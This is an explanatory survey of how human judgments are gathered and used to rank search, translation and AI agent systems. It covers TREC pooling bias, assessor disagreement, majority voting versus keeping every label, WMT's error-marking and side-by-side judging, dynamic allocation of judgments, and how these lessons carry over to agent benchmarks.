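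The comparison shows that large errors affecting every system alike can harm a ranking less than small errors that favor some systems. A simulated bias toward the crowd does not prove that real assessors have one, and the researchers regard it as a known weakness of such models. The direction of assessors' errors also matters. In simulations by Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff, which the same paper summarizes, assessors who accepted too few documents left rankings stable, while those who accepted too many disrupted them.

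Correcting real judgments can also change how systems compare. In TREC's Legal Track, teams could appeal a judgment, and a designated authority on the topic then decided the appeal. These corrections greatly changed the systems' relative scores. The runs there involved a great deal of human work, whereas most of the reassuring results come from automatic runs.

### The 2025 re-annotation

Since TREC-4, search systems have come to use neural networks, many of them trained on the output of other systems, and researchers now test them repeatedly on a few popular collections. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on one of these collections, from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track. The collection's 43 topics are short Bing queries with no description of what the user wanted. Its documents are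 short passages, which assessors grade on a four-point scale.

Eight researchers in the field re-judged the passages, with two assigned to each topic and an average of 1,125 judgments each. They often understood the queries differently. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined someone whose sibling had the condition and who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between them. That assessor rejected nearly every passage. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody can ask the person who typed the query which one they meant.

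On whether a passage was relevant, the overlap between old and new assessors was 0.45 to 0.48, much as in Voorhees's study. On the four-point scale, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.19. The rankings still stayed close to the official one, with a tau of 0.897 when Parry and colleagues mixed old and new judgments and 0.879 when they used new judgments alone.

The ranks of individual systems were less stable than these averages suggest. Rankers that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search fell significantly under the new judgments. Some small models trained to imitate larger ones also shifted significantly. Systems that used large language models often swapped places with systems that used smaller neural networks, even when their scores were comparatively far apart. According to Voorhees, such reversals should occur only between systems with similar scores.

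One possible explanation is that developers had unintentionally fitted their systems to the 2019 assessors' opinions. They pick the model that does best on the collection, use it to train the next one, and test that on the same collection. But the evidence is mixed. RankZephyr, a model trained on the output of larger language models, often moved up under the new judgments. The GPT-4o rankers were also more stable when they started from a better search engine's results. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the models' sensitivity to the order of the passages they receive, which would be a weakness of the rankers rather than a sign of overfitting.

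### Do test collections expire?

Parry and colleagues also scored the new human assessors as if they were search engines. They sorted the passages by the assessors' grades and evaluated this order against the official judgments. They used nDCG@10, a measure that covers the first ten results, is higher when better passages are nearer the top, and equals 1 when the order is ideal. The assessors scored about 0.81 at best, and the leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80.

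If competent people who read the queries for themselves score only 0.81 against a test collection's official judgments, the remaining 0.19 largely reflects one assessor's interpretation. A system that scores 0.90 has probably learned to predict that interpretation, and there is no reason to expect it to serve other users better. Once systems reach the human level, further gains on the collection are no longer evidence of progress, and researchers should retire it or at least stop using it to compare the best systems.

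The number has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, which is too wide to distinguish people from the leading systems. The assessors were eight academics, and those from outside the United States found the American topics difficult. A system that knows American culture could beat them by understanding what Bing's users usually meant, which would be a real improvement. The limit also applies only to the first ten results. The systems still found fewer of the relevant passages than the assessors did, so the collection can remain useful for measuring recall after it is no longer useful for measuring precision.

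### How agent benchmarks compare

No study like the TREC-4 one seems to exist for agents, so the reasoning here is by analogy with search. Agent benchmarks usually meet the condition that all agents attempt the same tasks and assessors judge them under the same instructions, but many have too few tasks. BASALT had four. With the s_task of 0.30 from the example above, four tasks leave a standard error of at least 0.15, no matter how many people watch the videos.

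The Remote Labor Index has a much larger sample, with 240 projects. Its automation rates for July 2026 mean that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of them and Opus 4.8 on 20. If the projects are a fair sample of such work, that gap is about two and a half standard errors and unlikely to be luck. The order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 15 projects, is still open. Even in the case most favorable to Opus, where it also succeeded on all of those 15, the two models differ on only five projects, and five coin tosses all come out the same way one time in 16.

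Adding tasks is also harder than in search, where a new topic costs a few paragraphs of text plus the judging. For an agent benchmark, someone has to build the task and then pay for each agent to attempt it, sometimes for hours. This changes the advice to prefer tasks over assessors. If a new task costs C, including both agents' attempts, and a single judgment costs c, the formula gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget when

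k = (s_assessor ÷ s_task) × √(C ÷ c).

With the values used earlier, one assessor per output is best when a task costs about as much as a judgment, and three are best when it costs 13 times as much, which is plausible for agents. Agents also add noise that most search engines don't, because the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating each task reduces the effect of this noise, but adding assessors does not.

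Agent benchmarks are most likely to fail the condition that the gap between systems exceeds the noise. TREC's rankings included weak runs as well as strong ones, and the many pairs that were easy to order kept tau high. People consult agent leaderboards mainly to choose among the top few entries, where rankings by LLM judges are also least dependable. Suppose two agents truly differ by 0.03 and the organizers want that gap to be twice the standard error. With the same values as before, they need about 950 tasks with one assessor per output, or 585 with three. At 11 minutes per judgment, as in the Remote Labor Index, the first design needs about 350 hours of assessors' time and the second about 640. Few organizers will pay for either, but they can report the two agents as tied at no extra cost.

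## Who should judge, and what should they be asked?

To remove a bias that all the assessors share, organizers have to change who judges or what they ask the assessors. They also have to decide how to treat disagreements among assessors. TREC lets one person settle them, many annotation projects take a vote, and a few shared tasks keep everyone's answer.

### One authority per task

In most TREC tracks, the person who writes a topic also judges its documents, but teams cannot ask that person what the topic means. The Legal Track, which imitated the search for evidence in a lawsuit, allowed such questions. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson et al., 2009) describes a round with an invented securities-fraud case, seven requests for documents, and 569,034 email messages from the energy company Enron. For each request, one lawyer, called the Topic Authority, decided which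 documents were relevant. This lawyer played the role of a senior attorney who must certify to a court that a client has handed over everything it should. Each team could use up to ten hours of the Topic Authority's time, by phone or email, and could send sample documents for a ruling.

The teams then sorted the whole collection into relevant and not relevant. Professional reviewers and volunteers, most of them law students, judged a sample for each request. Each team saw these judgments and could appeal any it thought wrong, with written reasons. The Topic Authority made the final ruling.

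Every team that appealed won at least 70 percent of its appeals on each request. On a request about "prepay transactions", the University of Waterloo disagreed with the reviewers about 497 documents, appealed 473 and won 462. The organizers threw out one batch because its reviewer had marked 64 percent of the documents as relevant, compared with an average of 9 percent in the other batches. The reviewer may have misread the assignment as covering all seven requests. In reflections published by the TREC Legal Track, the seven authorities wrote that the reviewers had made "many flagrant errors" and that some of the seven now had less confidence in human review.

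Hedin and colleagues measured how much appeals changed each run's F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. They divided the run's gain in F1 by the largest gain it could have made. A run that rose from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or half. This share correlated at 0.86 with the proportion of disagreements that the run's team had appealed.

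So a team's final score depended partly on how much effort it put into appeals, although the correlation overstates the effect. On five of the seven requests, the team that appealed most had also agreed most with the reviewers before appeals. A team that understood what the lawyer wanted would search well and know which judgments to contest. On a request about contacts with financial analysts, one team appealed nothing and the other contested only a few of the judgments it disagreed with. Hedin and colleagues consider the scores for that request unreliable, and they wanted later rounds to depend less on the teams' initiative in finding errors.

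When one person has the final say, their decision defines the right answer, so none has to exist beforehand. This makes sense when the task belongs to somebody, as with the holiday photographs. But that person may change their mind. The lawyers reported that their idea of relevance became more refined during the review, and that some teams based their appeals on simple rules that the lawyers had since qualified in talks with other teams.

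Most teams also asked little of the lawyers, and 20 of the 24 runs came from teams that used less than half the time available for questions. Runs with more consultation tended to score higher, but the margin of error around the 0.42 correlation included zero. The lawyers thought the quality of the questions mattered more than the quantity. They found it easier to rule on particular documents than on categories in the abstract.

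### Majority vote

The Remote Labor Index takes the majority verdict of three assessors. *FiRE* (2026), a translation benchmark, does the same for comparisons between pairs of translations and discards the few items on which all three assessors chose different labels.

A vote makes sense if there is one right answer and each assessor is more likely than not to find it. Suppose three assessors judge whether an agent's work is acceptable, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent. But if the work contains a flaw that only a specialist would notice, and each assessor has a 40 percent chance of spotting it, the majority catches it only 35 percent of the time, less often than one assessor picked at random. The laypeople and unpaid students in the health-search study made systematic mistakes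 of this kind, which a vote would have reinforced.

Some three-way splits may come from defective items, but others may occur because competent people want different things. Discarding them all as defective makes the benchmark easier to agree on than the task it represents.

### Keeping every label

The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, which began in 2021, treat disagreement between assessors as information. Their organizers have several people label each item, for example by marking whether a message is offensive, and ask systems to predict how the labels are distributed.

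In 2023 the organizers scored these predictions with cross-entropy, which penalizes a system for giving low probability to labels that people chose. Suppose six of ten people call a message offensive. A system that puts the probability of "offensive" at 60 percent scores −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67, the best (lowest) possible score. A system that puts it at 95 percent scores 1.23. Both systems would count as correct if they were scored against the majority vote. In 2025 the organizers also asked systems to predict each person's answer.

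This approach allows for several right answers, or for none that everyone would accept, and it can also be used to rank systems. In search, Maddalena and co-authors designed an effectiveness measure that uses all the judgments of a document, and they questioned the common assumption that high agreement proves high quality.

The choice between taking a majority vote and keeping every label can decide which agent wins. Suppose ten assessors judge two agents on ten tasks. On every task, six assessors approve of agent A's work and four reject it. Agent B satisfies all ten assessors on six tasks and none on the other four. By majority vote, A passes ten tasks and B passes six, but by average approval they tie at 60 percent. Both results are valid. A has probably settled on a style that a minority dislikes, while B fails outright on some tasks, and a buyer would want to know which problem each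 agent has.

Keeping every label also means keeping careless ones, which somebody still has to find and remove. The reviewer who marked 64 percent of a batch as relevant was being careless, not expressing a minority opinion about prepay transactions.

### Professionals marking errors, crowds giving scores

WMT, the translation campaign, has changed both its assessors and the questions it asks them. In direct assessment, an assessor gives each translation a single number for overall quality. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each stretch of text that contains an error and record the error's type and severity. Error span annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise in which assessors mark errors as minor or major, without recording the type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues,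 2024) describes the 2024 round, which used ESA.

An MQM score is a weighted count of errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave most minor errors a weight of 1 and major errors a weight of 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets 7 penalty points. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, used this scheme to score the best systems from WMT's 2020 round for English to German and Chinese to English. Their ranking differed substantially from WMT's, which was based on crowd workers' overall scores. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, while the crowd workers had scored some machine systems as high as human translations or higher. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' judgments more closely than the crowd workers' scores did.

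A likely explanation is that a fluent sentence makes a good impression even when it mistranslates the original, while an assessor who has to mark errors must check it against the original. But both the assessors and the question differed in this comparison, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in which only the rating form changed. The same professional translators judged four translations with the old form of ESA and with a revised one, which had clearer guidelines, a tutorial, and a scale in steps of five with a description for each range. Two assessors' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 13.4 points under the revised form and 15.9 under the old one. With the revised form, the translators also marked more errors, 3.5 per segment (roughly a paragraph) instead of 2.8, and took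 167 seconds instead of 151. They had used the old form before but not the new one, so practice does not explain the improvement.

### Several outputs on one screen

The same study's main experiment tested how many translations an assessor should see at once. In contrastive ESA, the assessor sees several translations of a document side by side, marks the errors in each and scores each separately. The scores are still absolute, so organizers can average them without a model such as TrueSkill.

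The material came from WMT's 2025 round and consisted of 97 English segments of 10 to 120 words, in 38 documents, with ten Japanese translations of each segment. Nine translations came from machines and one from a professional translator. Two of the ten appeared twice to check whether assessors gave the same output the same score. Professional translators judged the twelve outputs one, two, three or four at a time, and a second set of assessors repeated all the work. Each assessor saw all twelve outputs for a given document in the same layout.

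| Outputs per screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between two assessors (points) | Difference between an assessor's own two scores (points) | Errors marked per segment | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.797 |

Stability is the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from a random subset of the judgments and the ranking from all of them. Zouhar and colleagues recommend three outputs per screen, which cut the time per segment by 31 percent and gave the lowest disagreement between assessors. The baseline is the revised form with a single output, not the older ESA.

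The saving in time is more convincing than the gain in quality. With three outputs on the screen, disagreement between assessors fell by 15 percent, but the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank by about 17 percent, from 22.4 points to 18.7. Relative to the differences they were trying to measure, assessors disagreed about as much as before. This fits the stability figures, which barely changed. Part of the time saving came from assessors marking about a fifth fewer errors, and the time they spent per marked error fell by only 13 percent. With three outputs, the time per segment nearly halved for news and fell by 29 percent for short narrated videos, but it did not fall for social media posts.

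The layout also affected the ranking. The professional translator's work came fifth when assessors saw one output at a time and third when they saw three. Its score rose by 5.8 points, while the leading machine system's rose by 2.8. The experiment can't show which ranking is right, but an assessor who reads rival translations may notice choices in the human one that they would otherwise miss.

One risk of side-by-side judging is that an average output may look poor beside an excellent one. Zouhar and colleagues compared the same system's scores beside stronger and weaker neighbors and found that a stronger neighbor lowered its score by about half a point on average. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the number of outputs and how the researchers measured the neighbors' strength. The two leading systems were only 0.6 points apart in the three-output layout, so the effect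 could matter if organizers always showed one of them beside strong rivals. Random grouping prevents this, though weak systems still have stronger neighbors more often than good systems do. That widens the score gaps slightly but should seldom change the ranking.

WMT (2026) announced contrastive judging as one of the year's largest changes.

### More judgments for the leaders

Campaigns usually judge every system on the same number of items. This wastes effort if the main goal is to find the best system, because hundreds of judgments go to systems that were clearly behind after the first few dozen. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding during the evaluation which system to judge next.

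Their simplest method starts by having assessors judge five items for every system. A program then repeatedly picks a system at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank in the current standings, and assessors judge it on the next item in a fixed list. A system that rises in the standings therefore starts to receive more judgments immediately. All systems go through the list in the same order, so any two share as many judged items as possible.

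Suppose four systems share 300 judgments. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 add up to 25/12, so the leader gets 144 judgments and the others get 72, 48 and 36, instead of 75 each. (This ignores the five starting items and assumes that the standings stay the same.)

The 1/rank rule follows from giving more weight to placing the top systems correctly. Let w be a system's weight. If single scores have variance σ², a system's average over n judgments has variance σ²/n. The organizers want to minimize the sum of w·σ²/n over all systems with a fixed total number of judgments. At the best allocation, moving one judgment between systems gains nothing, so w/n² must be the same for every system, which makes n proportional to √w. Zouhar and colleagues set w to 1/rank², so n is proportional to 1/rank. Organizers who care equally about every rank should set all the weights equal, which means dividing the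 judgments equally.

The proof assumes that the systems' average scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance per judgment for every system. It also assumes that every judgment costs the same and that the items come in random order. It minimizes the variance of the scores as a stand-in for ranking errors, so it ignores how far apart the systems are. As a result, the rule keeps assigning judgments to the leading system even when it is far ahead. Zouhar and colleagues offer a second method that accounts for both the gaps between systems and unequal variances, but it did about as well as the simple one.

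The researchers tested the methods by replaying 290,000 human judgments from 37 WMT campaigns, which averaged 15 systems each. A version of Kendall's tau that gives most weight to the top ranks rose from 0.924 with equal allocation to 0.951 with the 1/rank rule, averaged over different budgets. Ordinary tau fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.885, and a version that gives more weight to the lower ranks fell from 0.920 to 0.897.

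Giving more judgments to the top systems makes comparisons among lower-ranked systems less precise. With 15 systems, the leader receives 30 percent of the judgments instead of 7, and every system from fifth place down receives less than an equal share. Under the assumptions of the proof, the standard error of the difference between the top two shrinks by 42 percent, while that between the last two grows by 79 percent. A team that enters a modest system to find out whether this year's version beats last year's will get a much less precise answer. With four systems, the standard error for the top two falls by only 12 percent, while that for second against third place rises by 14 percent.

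The order of items matters more under dynamic allocation than under equal allocation. If the easy items come first, judges score the weaker systems only on those, and the systems' averages come out too high. In that case, the top-weighted tau fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 of equal allocation. Estimating each item's difficulty and filling in the missing scores raised it to 0.903. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that judges may become stricter as the evaluation goes on, because they see better and better outputs.

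WMT adopted dynamic allocation in 2026, partly so that people could judge nearly every submission. In earlier rounds, it used automatic scores to drop weak systems before human judging. Anyone who reuses the judgments to compare two systems now has to check which items assessors judged for both. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyzes automatically selected translations in that round, compares systems only on segments where assessors judged both, and treats its own leaderboard position as merely descriptive.

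### From paragraphs to agent trajectories

Evidence from human judges supports the contrastive and dynamic methods for translations, mostly of one or a few paragraphs. An agent's trajectory, the full record of what it did, may run to hundreds of steps, so the case for using these methods on trajectories rests on analogy.

The Topic Authority role applies most directly to judging agents. If a task has an owner, they can answer questions beforehand and rule on disputed verdicts afterwards. The lawyers' preference for concrete examples suggests showing the owner of the photographs a few difficult groups of shots and recording their choices, instead of asking for a general rule. Appeals would also be useful, since an agent's developers know where to look for an assessor's mistakes, but a neutral person should check a sample of the verdicts that nobody appealed.

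Marking errors is harder. If an agent misreads a date in its third step and files forty photographs in the wrong folder, an assessor could count one error or forty-one, or perhaps none if the agent notices and moves them back. MQM's weights do not determine which count is right. An overall score alongside the marked errors, as in ESA, at least lets the assessor record how much the mistake mattered.

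Side-by-side judging saves time in translation partly because the assessor reads the source text only once. Three agents given the same instructions and files may have little in common after their first few actions, so an assessor would have to follow three separate histories and remember the first while reading the third. Finished products, such as three floor plans for the same client, are closer to the translation case. Zouhar and colleagues included videos, but their assessors spent under two minutes per segment, compared with 11 minutes per deliverable in the Remote Labor Index.

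The mathematics of dynamic allocation is easier to adapt to agents than its assumptions are. If agents differ in cost per task, c, and in the standard deviation of their scores, σ, the same derivation makes n proportional to σ × √(w/c). Both differences can be large. On a pass-or-fail benchmark where agents succeed on a fraction p of tasks, the variance is p(1 − p). At the Remote Labor Index's July 2026 rates, that is 0.133 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.059 for GPT-5.5, so the better agent needs more judgments for the same precision, whereas in the WMT data better systems had lower variance.

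Zouhar and colleagues also tested the 1/rank rule on pass-or-fail scores for 50 imaginary systems, and it raised the top-weighted tau from 0.938 to 0.979. But they generated those scores from a formula and assumed that running the systems cost almost nothing. An agent that works on a project for 24 hours is expensive to run even before anyone judges the result. Dynamic allocation could save much of that expense if organizers ran weaker agents on fewer tasks, but the organizers would then have to run and judge the agents in stages instead of collecting all the outputs first.

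## Does judging only some outputs disadvantage new systems?

TREC counts documents outside the pool as not relevant. This hardly affects the systems that contributed to the pool, because assessors read their top results. But it may be unfair to a later system that finds relevant documents no earlier system ranked highly.

### Three systems and a latecomer

Suppose the topic is "solar power on farms" and three systems, A, B and C, each return two documents. The organizers merge the lists and remove duplicates, leaving a pool of three documents, P, Q and R. An assessor reads them and marks P and R relevant and Q not relevant. The scoring program then calculates each system's average precision.

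A year later, somebody builds system D, which ranks document S first and R second. S is an article about growing lettuce under photovoltaic panels, and the user would have been delighted with it. But it never mentions "solar power", and none of the earlier systems returned it. No assessor has read S, so the program counts it as wrong.

| System | Documents returned | Score from the pool | Score once an assessor has read S |
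|---|---|---|---|
| A | P, Q | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | P, R | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | Q, R | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| D | S, R | 0.25 | 0.67 |

D ties with C for last place under the pool's judgments, but ties with B for first once S is judged. There are now three relevant documents to find instead of two, which lowers the scores of A, B and C by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

### Leaving one group out

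Nobody knows which documents future systems will find, but researchers can treat a past participant as if it were new. Justin Zobel did this in 1998 with several early TREC collections. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes the procedure. For each run, the researcher deletes the relevant documents that only that run contributed to the pool, scores the run again and records the change. Since runs from the same group tend to return similar documents, a stricter version deletes all relevant documents that only that group contributed.

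Zobel found average score changes of 0.5 percent for TREC-5 and 2.2 percent for TREC-3. The stricter version of the test gave 0.8 percent for TREC-8. Changing the assessors or topics can change scores by as much, so researchers considered these collections reusable. Two collections for cross-language search had larger average changes, 6.3 and 8.0 percent, and few groups had taken part in some of the languages.

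Zobel also concluded that the pools had missed many relevant documents. According to a TREC slide about the study, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, although some topics had far more than others. If every system loses about the same amount of credit, the ranking can be fair even with incomplete judgments.

The toy example shows that this test can miss bias. Two systems found P and two found R, so leaving out A, B or C removes nothing from the pool and changes no scores. The test detects no bias, even though D ranks last. Leaving out past participants can only predict the pool's effect on a newcomer that differs from them about as much as they differ from one another.

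### When title words fill the pool

Buckley and colleagues discovered a biased pool because one participant was unusual. In 2005, TREC built a collection from about a million newswire articles and reused 50 topics from an older collection half the size. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents to the pool. One run, from Buckley's company Sabir Research, built its queries from the 250 terms that occurred most often in the documents assessors had judged relevant in the older collection, instead of relying on the words of the topics.

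The Sabir run scored only slightly above the median. But it put 2,750 documents in the pool, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. That was a higher share than for any earlier run in TREC's main collections. Without those relevant documents in the pool, the run's score would have been 23 percent lower. The next largest drop was 12 percent, and no other run lost more than 8 percent.

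To find out what the other runs had missed, the researchers measured how often the words in a topic's title occurred in its relevant documents. On average, a title word appeared in 72 percent of the known relevant documents in the new collection, compared with 59 percent in the old one. The new collection had the higher figure for 48 of the 50 topics. Among the relevant documents that only Sabir had found, the average was 53 percent.

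Search engines rank documents that contain the query's words first. A larger collection has more of these documents, and at some size they fill all 55 places that a run contributes to the pool. Relevant documents that use other words then rank too low for any assessor to read them. Larger collections therefore need deeper pools.

TREC could not make its pools deep enough for its collections of 25 million web pages. A word from the topic's title appeared in about 80 percent of the documents at rank 100, where the deeper of the two pools ended, and in about 68 percent at rank 1,000. Yet the leave-one-group-out test gave an average change of only 3.9 percent for the 2005 web collection. The change was small because most runs had searched with the title words and so had missed the same kinds of documents.

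Comparisons between systems that contributed to the pool remain fair. The bias can only lower the scores of systems that didn't contribute, so if a new method beats the published results, the win is valid. But the bias can hide real improvements in other new methods, such as those that search by meaning instead of by matching words.

### Neural systems on old collections

Neural search engines are meant to match a query about solar power to a page about photovoltaic panels, so many researchers suspected that the old TREC collections would undervalue them. Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8, using two keyword-based runs and three neural ones. They pooled the top 50 documents from each of these five runs and from 52 of the original runs that had not contributed to the 1999 pools. TREC assessors then judged the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged before.

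Only 158 of the newly judged documents were relevant, and the assessors found none for 18 of the 50 topics. The two neural runs that gained most each had 23 newly relevant documents, fewer than one for every two topics. With the new judgments added, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of all 134 runs was 0.993, so about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order.

This is strong evidence for TREC-8, whose pools were deep and included runs from manual searches, but weaker evidence about neural search in general. None of the three neural models had been adapted to the collection, and two scored below a plain keyword search. A better model might find more relevant documents that the pools missed. Voorhees and colleagues think serious harm is unlikely even then, because a system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many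 topics.

Shallow pools are much less reliable. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) took the runs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, whose pools included the top ten results of both neural and traditional systems. They rebuilt the pools from only about half of the traditional runs and used them to score the remaining runs. On nDCG@10, tau with the official ranking was 0.68 for document search and 0.61 for passage search, so 16 to 19 percent of system pairs were in the wrong order. The rebuilt pools tended to underrate the neural systems. Pools made from half of the neural runs did better (tau of 0.85 and 0.88), and they ranked even the traditional systems at least as well as the traditional pools did.

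Part of this gap comes from the number of runs, since each task had only 11 traditional runs and more than twice as many neural ones. But the difference in run counts cannot explain why the same traditional pools ranked traditional systems fairly well, with a tau of 0.77 to 0.79, and neural systems worse.

### One model family at a time

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-group-out test of 11 current search engines on four benchmarks. Ten used one of five embedding models, either alone or combined with keyword search, and the other used keywords only. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. GPT-4.1, standing in for human assessors, judged every document that any system ranked in its top 100. The researchers then removed one model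 family at a time, treated the documents that only that family had found as not relevant, and counted the pairs of systems that changed order.

| Benchmark | Pairs in the wrong order | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA (questions about finance) | 8 | 0.033 |
| TREC-COVID (research on the coronavirus) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| NQ (questions put to Google) | 0 | 0.008 |

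The harm depends on the benchmark. On NQ, the documents returned by different families overlapped more, and leaving one family out did little harm. The test may also understate the harm to a truly new design, because each embedding model appeared in a system that also used keyword search. Removing one such system left four similar ones in the pool.

Judging the documents that each new system added removed all 19 errors. This had to happen, because Nelson and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the ranking based on all of GPT-4.1's judgments, and judging the missing documents restores the full set. The result shows that gaps in the pool caused the errors, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4.1's ranking was right.

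### Deeper and more varied pools

The obvious remedy is to judge more documents from more kinds of systems, but organizers can also make better use of the same budget. In move-to-front pooling, assessors keep reading from a run until they reach an irrelevant document, then switch to another run. Buckley and colleagues calculated that assessors using this method would find 79 percent of the relevant documents in an official pool while reading only 48 percent of the irrelevant ones. The budget for a pool of depth 100 would then reach a depth of about 200, still far too shallow for 25 million web pages. Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023), in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?*, warn that such methods, which choose the next document based on the judgments so far, may introduce biases of their own and make a collection harder to reuse.

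The variety of runs in a pool may matter more than how deeply they are judged. In TREC-8, 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents came only from runs in which people helped with the search. When Voorhees and colleagues deleted these documents and tried to recover them from the newer runs, including the neural ones, they got back fewer than 100. But human searchers are expensive, and variety doesn't guarantee an unbiased pool. The 2005 newswire pool was unusually varied but still biased, and the bias was noticed only because of an odd run from Sabir.

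Another approach is to choose topics that assessors can finish judging. In 2021 the passage collection of TREC's Deep Learning track grew nearly sixteenfold, and the judging budget ran out before assessors had found a reasonably complete set of relevant passages. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes the changes made the following year. Assessors judged only one passage from each cluster of near-duplicates, and a program repeatedly suggested the unread passages most likely to be relevant. The organizers kept a topic only if less than 40 percent of its judged passages were relevant. This left 76 topics and a collection that the organizers trust more. But the collection can't be used to measure how systems perform on topics with many relevant passages, because those topics were removed.

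### Measures that skip unjudged documents

Buckley and Voorhees (2004) introduced a score called bpref, which ignores unjudged documents instead of counting them as wrong. It depends only on whether a system ranks documents that assessors judged relevant above those they judged not relevant:

bpref = (1 ÷ R) × the sum of (1 − n ÷ min(R, N)).

R is the number of documents judged relevant, and N is the number judged not relevant. The sum covers the relevant documents that the system returned. For each one, n is the number of documents judged not relevant that the system ranked above it, up to R.

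In the toy example, R is 2 and N is 1. System D returned one known relevant document with no judged non-relevant document above it, so its bpref is (1 ÷ 2) × 1 = 0.5. A also gets 0.5, B gets 1 and C gets 0. D has moved up from last place to a tie for second, but it still gets no credit for S.

Bpref agrees closely with average precision when the judgments are complete, and it remains more reliable as judgments go missing. It requires no extra work, but it can't correct for bias in which documents were judged. If nearly all the known relevant documents contain the title words, bpref measures how well a system finds documents with title words. On the large web collections, it ranked the participating systems almost exactly as average precision did, so it did not reveal the bias that Buckley and colleagues suspected.

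### Sampling with known probabilities

Assessors can also judge a random sample of documents, provided that the organizers record how likely each document was to be drawn. A document with a small chance then counts for more, because it stands for many that nobody read. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, estimate a system's score from n random draws as

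estimate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of (relevance × weight ÷ q),

where the weight is what a fully relevant document at that rank adds to the system's score, and q is the probability that a draw picks the document. On each draw, a document contributes relevance × weight ÷ q with probability q, which averages out to relevance × weight. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however few documents the assessors read.

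A later system can be scored with the same judgments, since only the weights change. But every relevant document it returns must have had some chance of being drawn for judging. A traditional pool gives documents outside it no chance, and no formula can correct for that. Organizers can instead add a small probability of being drawn to every document in the collection. Increasing that probability makes the judgments more suitable for future systems but makes current systems' scores less precise.

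Schnabel and colleagues tested their sampling method on TREC-8 runs whose top 100 documents all had judgments, so the true scores were known. They allowed five judgments per topic. One system had a true score of 6.96 on a measure that sums the relevance of its results, giving less weight to lower ranks. Judging only its top five documents gave 1.93. Sampling gave 6.86 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.76 across samples. Another system's true score was 7.48, so a single sample could easily put the two in the wrong order.

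In 2006, TREC tried combining pooling with random sampling for its large web collection. Assessors judged a shallow pool and then a random sample of further documents, drawn using what they had learned from the pool. Soboroff (2007) reports that the systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

### Judging on arrival

The most direct remedy is to judge any documents a new system returns that nobody has judged. Nelson and colleagues did this while choosing a search engine for financial news. They began with 5 configurations and had 62 after four weeks. Because the configurations often returned the same documents, they needed 766,350 judgments instead of the 3.8 million required to evaluate each one separately.

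New judgments lower the old systems' scores, as they did in the toy example. On one topic, all the old systems lose the same proportion of their scores, so their order stays the same. That proportion differs between topics, so their order by average score can in principle change. Nelson and colleagues added their 11 test systems in 500 random orders on each benchmark, and only pairs of systems with scores within 0.001 of each other swapped places.

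GPT-4.1 made the 766,350 judgments for about $800. TREC-8's assessors made roughly a ninth as many, and few organizers could pay people to make so many more. Even if they needed fewer judgments, organizers would have to keep assessors available for as long as new systems might appear, and a new assessor may be stricter than the one who judged the older systems.

### Rubrics, tests and fixed opponents

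A pool is an answer key made from what earlier systems found. Some agent benchmarks also base their answer keys on earlier solutions, so they may penalize new approaches in the same way. This is an inference from studies of search systems, since none of the studies above tested agents that carry out tasks.

Suppose evaluators write a rubric, or grading checklist, after reading several good analyses of a dataset. All the analyses deleted the outliers before fitting a line, so the rubric awards two points for deleting outliers. An agent that instead uses a fitting method that outliers barely affect will lose the two points, even if its analysis is better.

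Tests that come from one accepted patch carry a similar risk. A programmer fixes a bug and writes tests to confirm the fix, and a benchmark later uses those tests to grade agents. If the tests check the exact wording of the programmer's error message, an agent that fixes the bug but words the message differently will fail.

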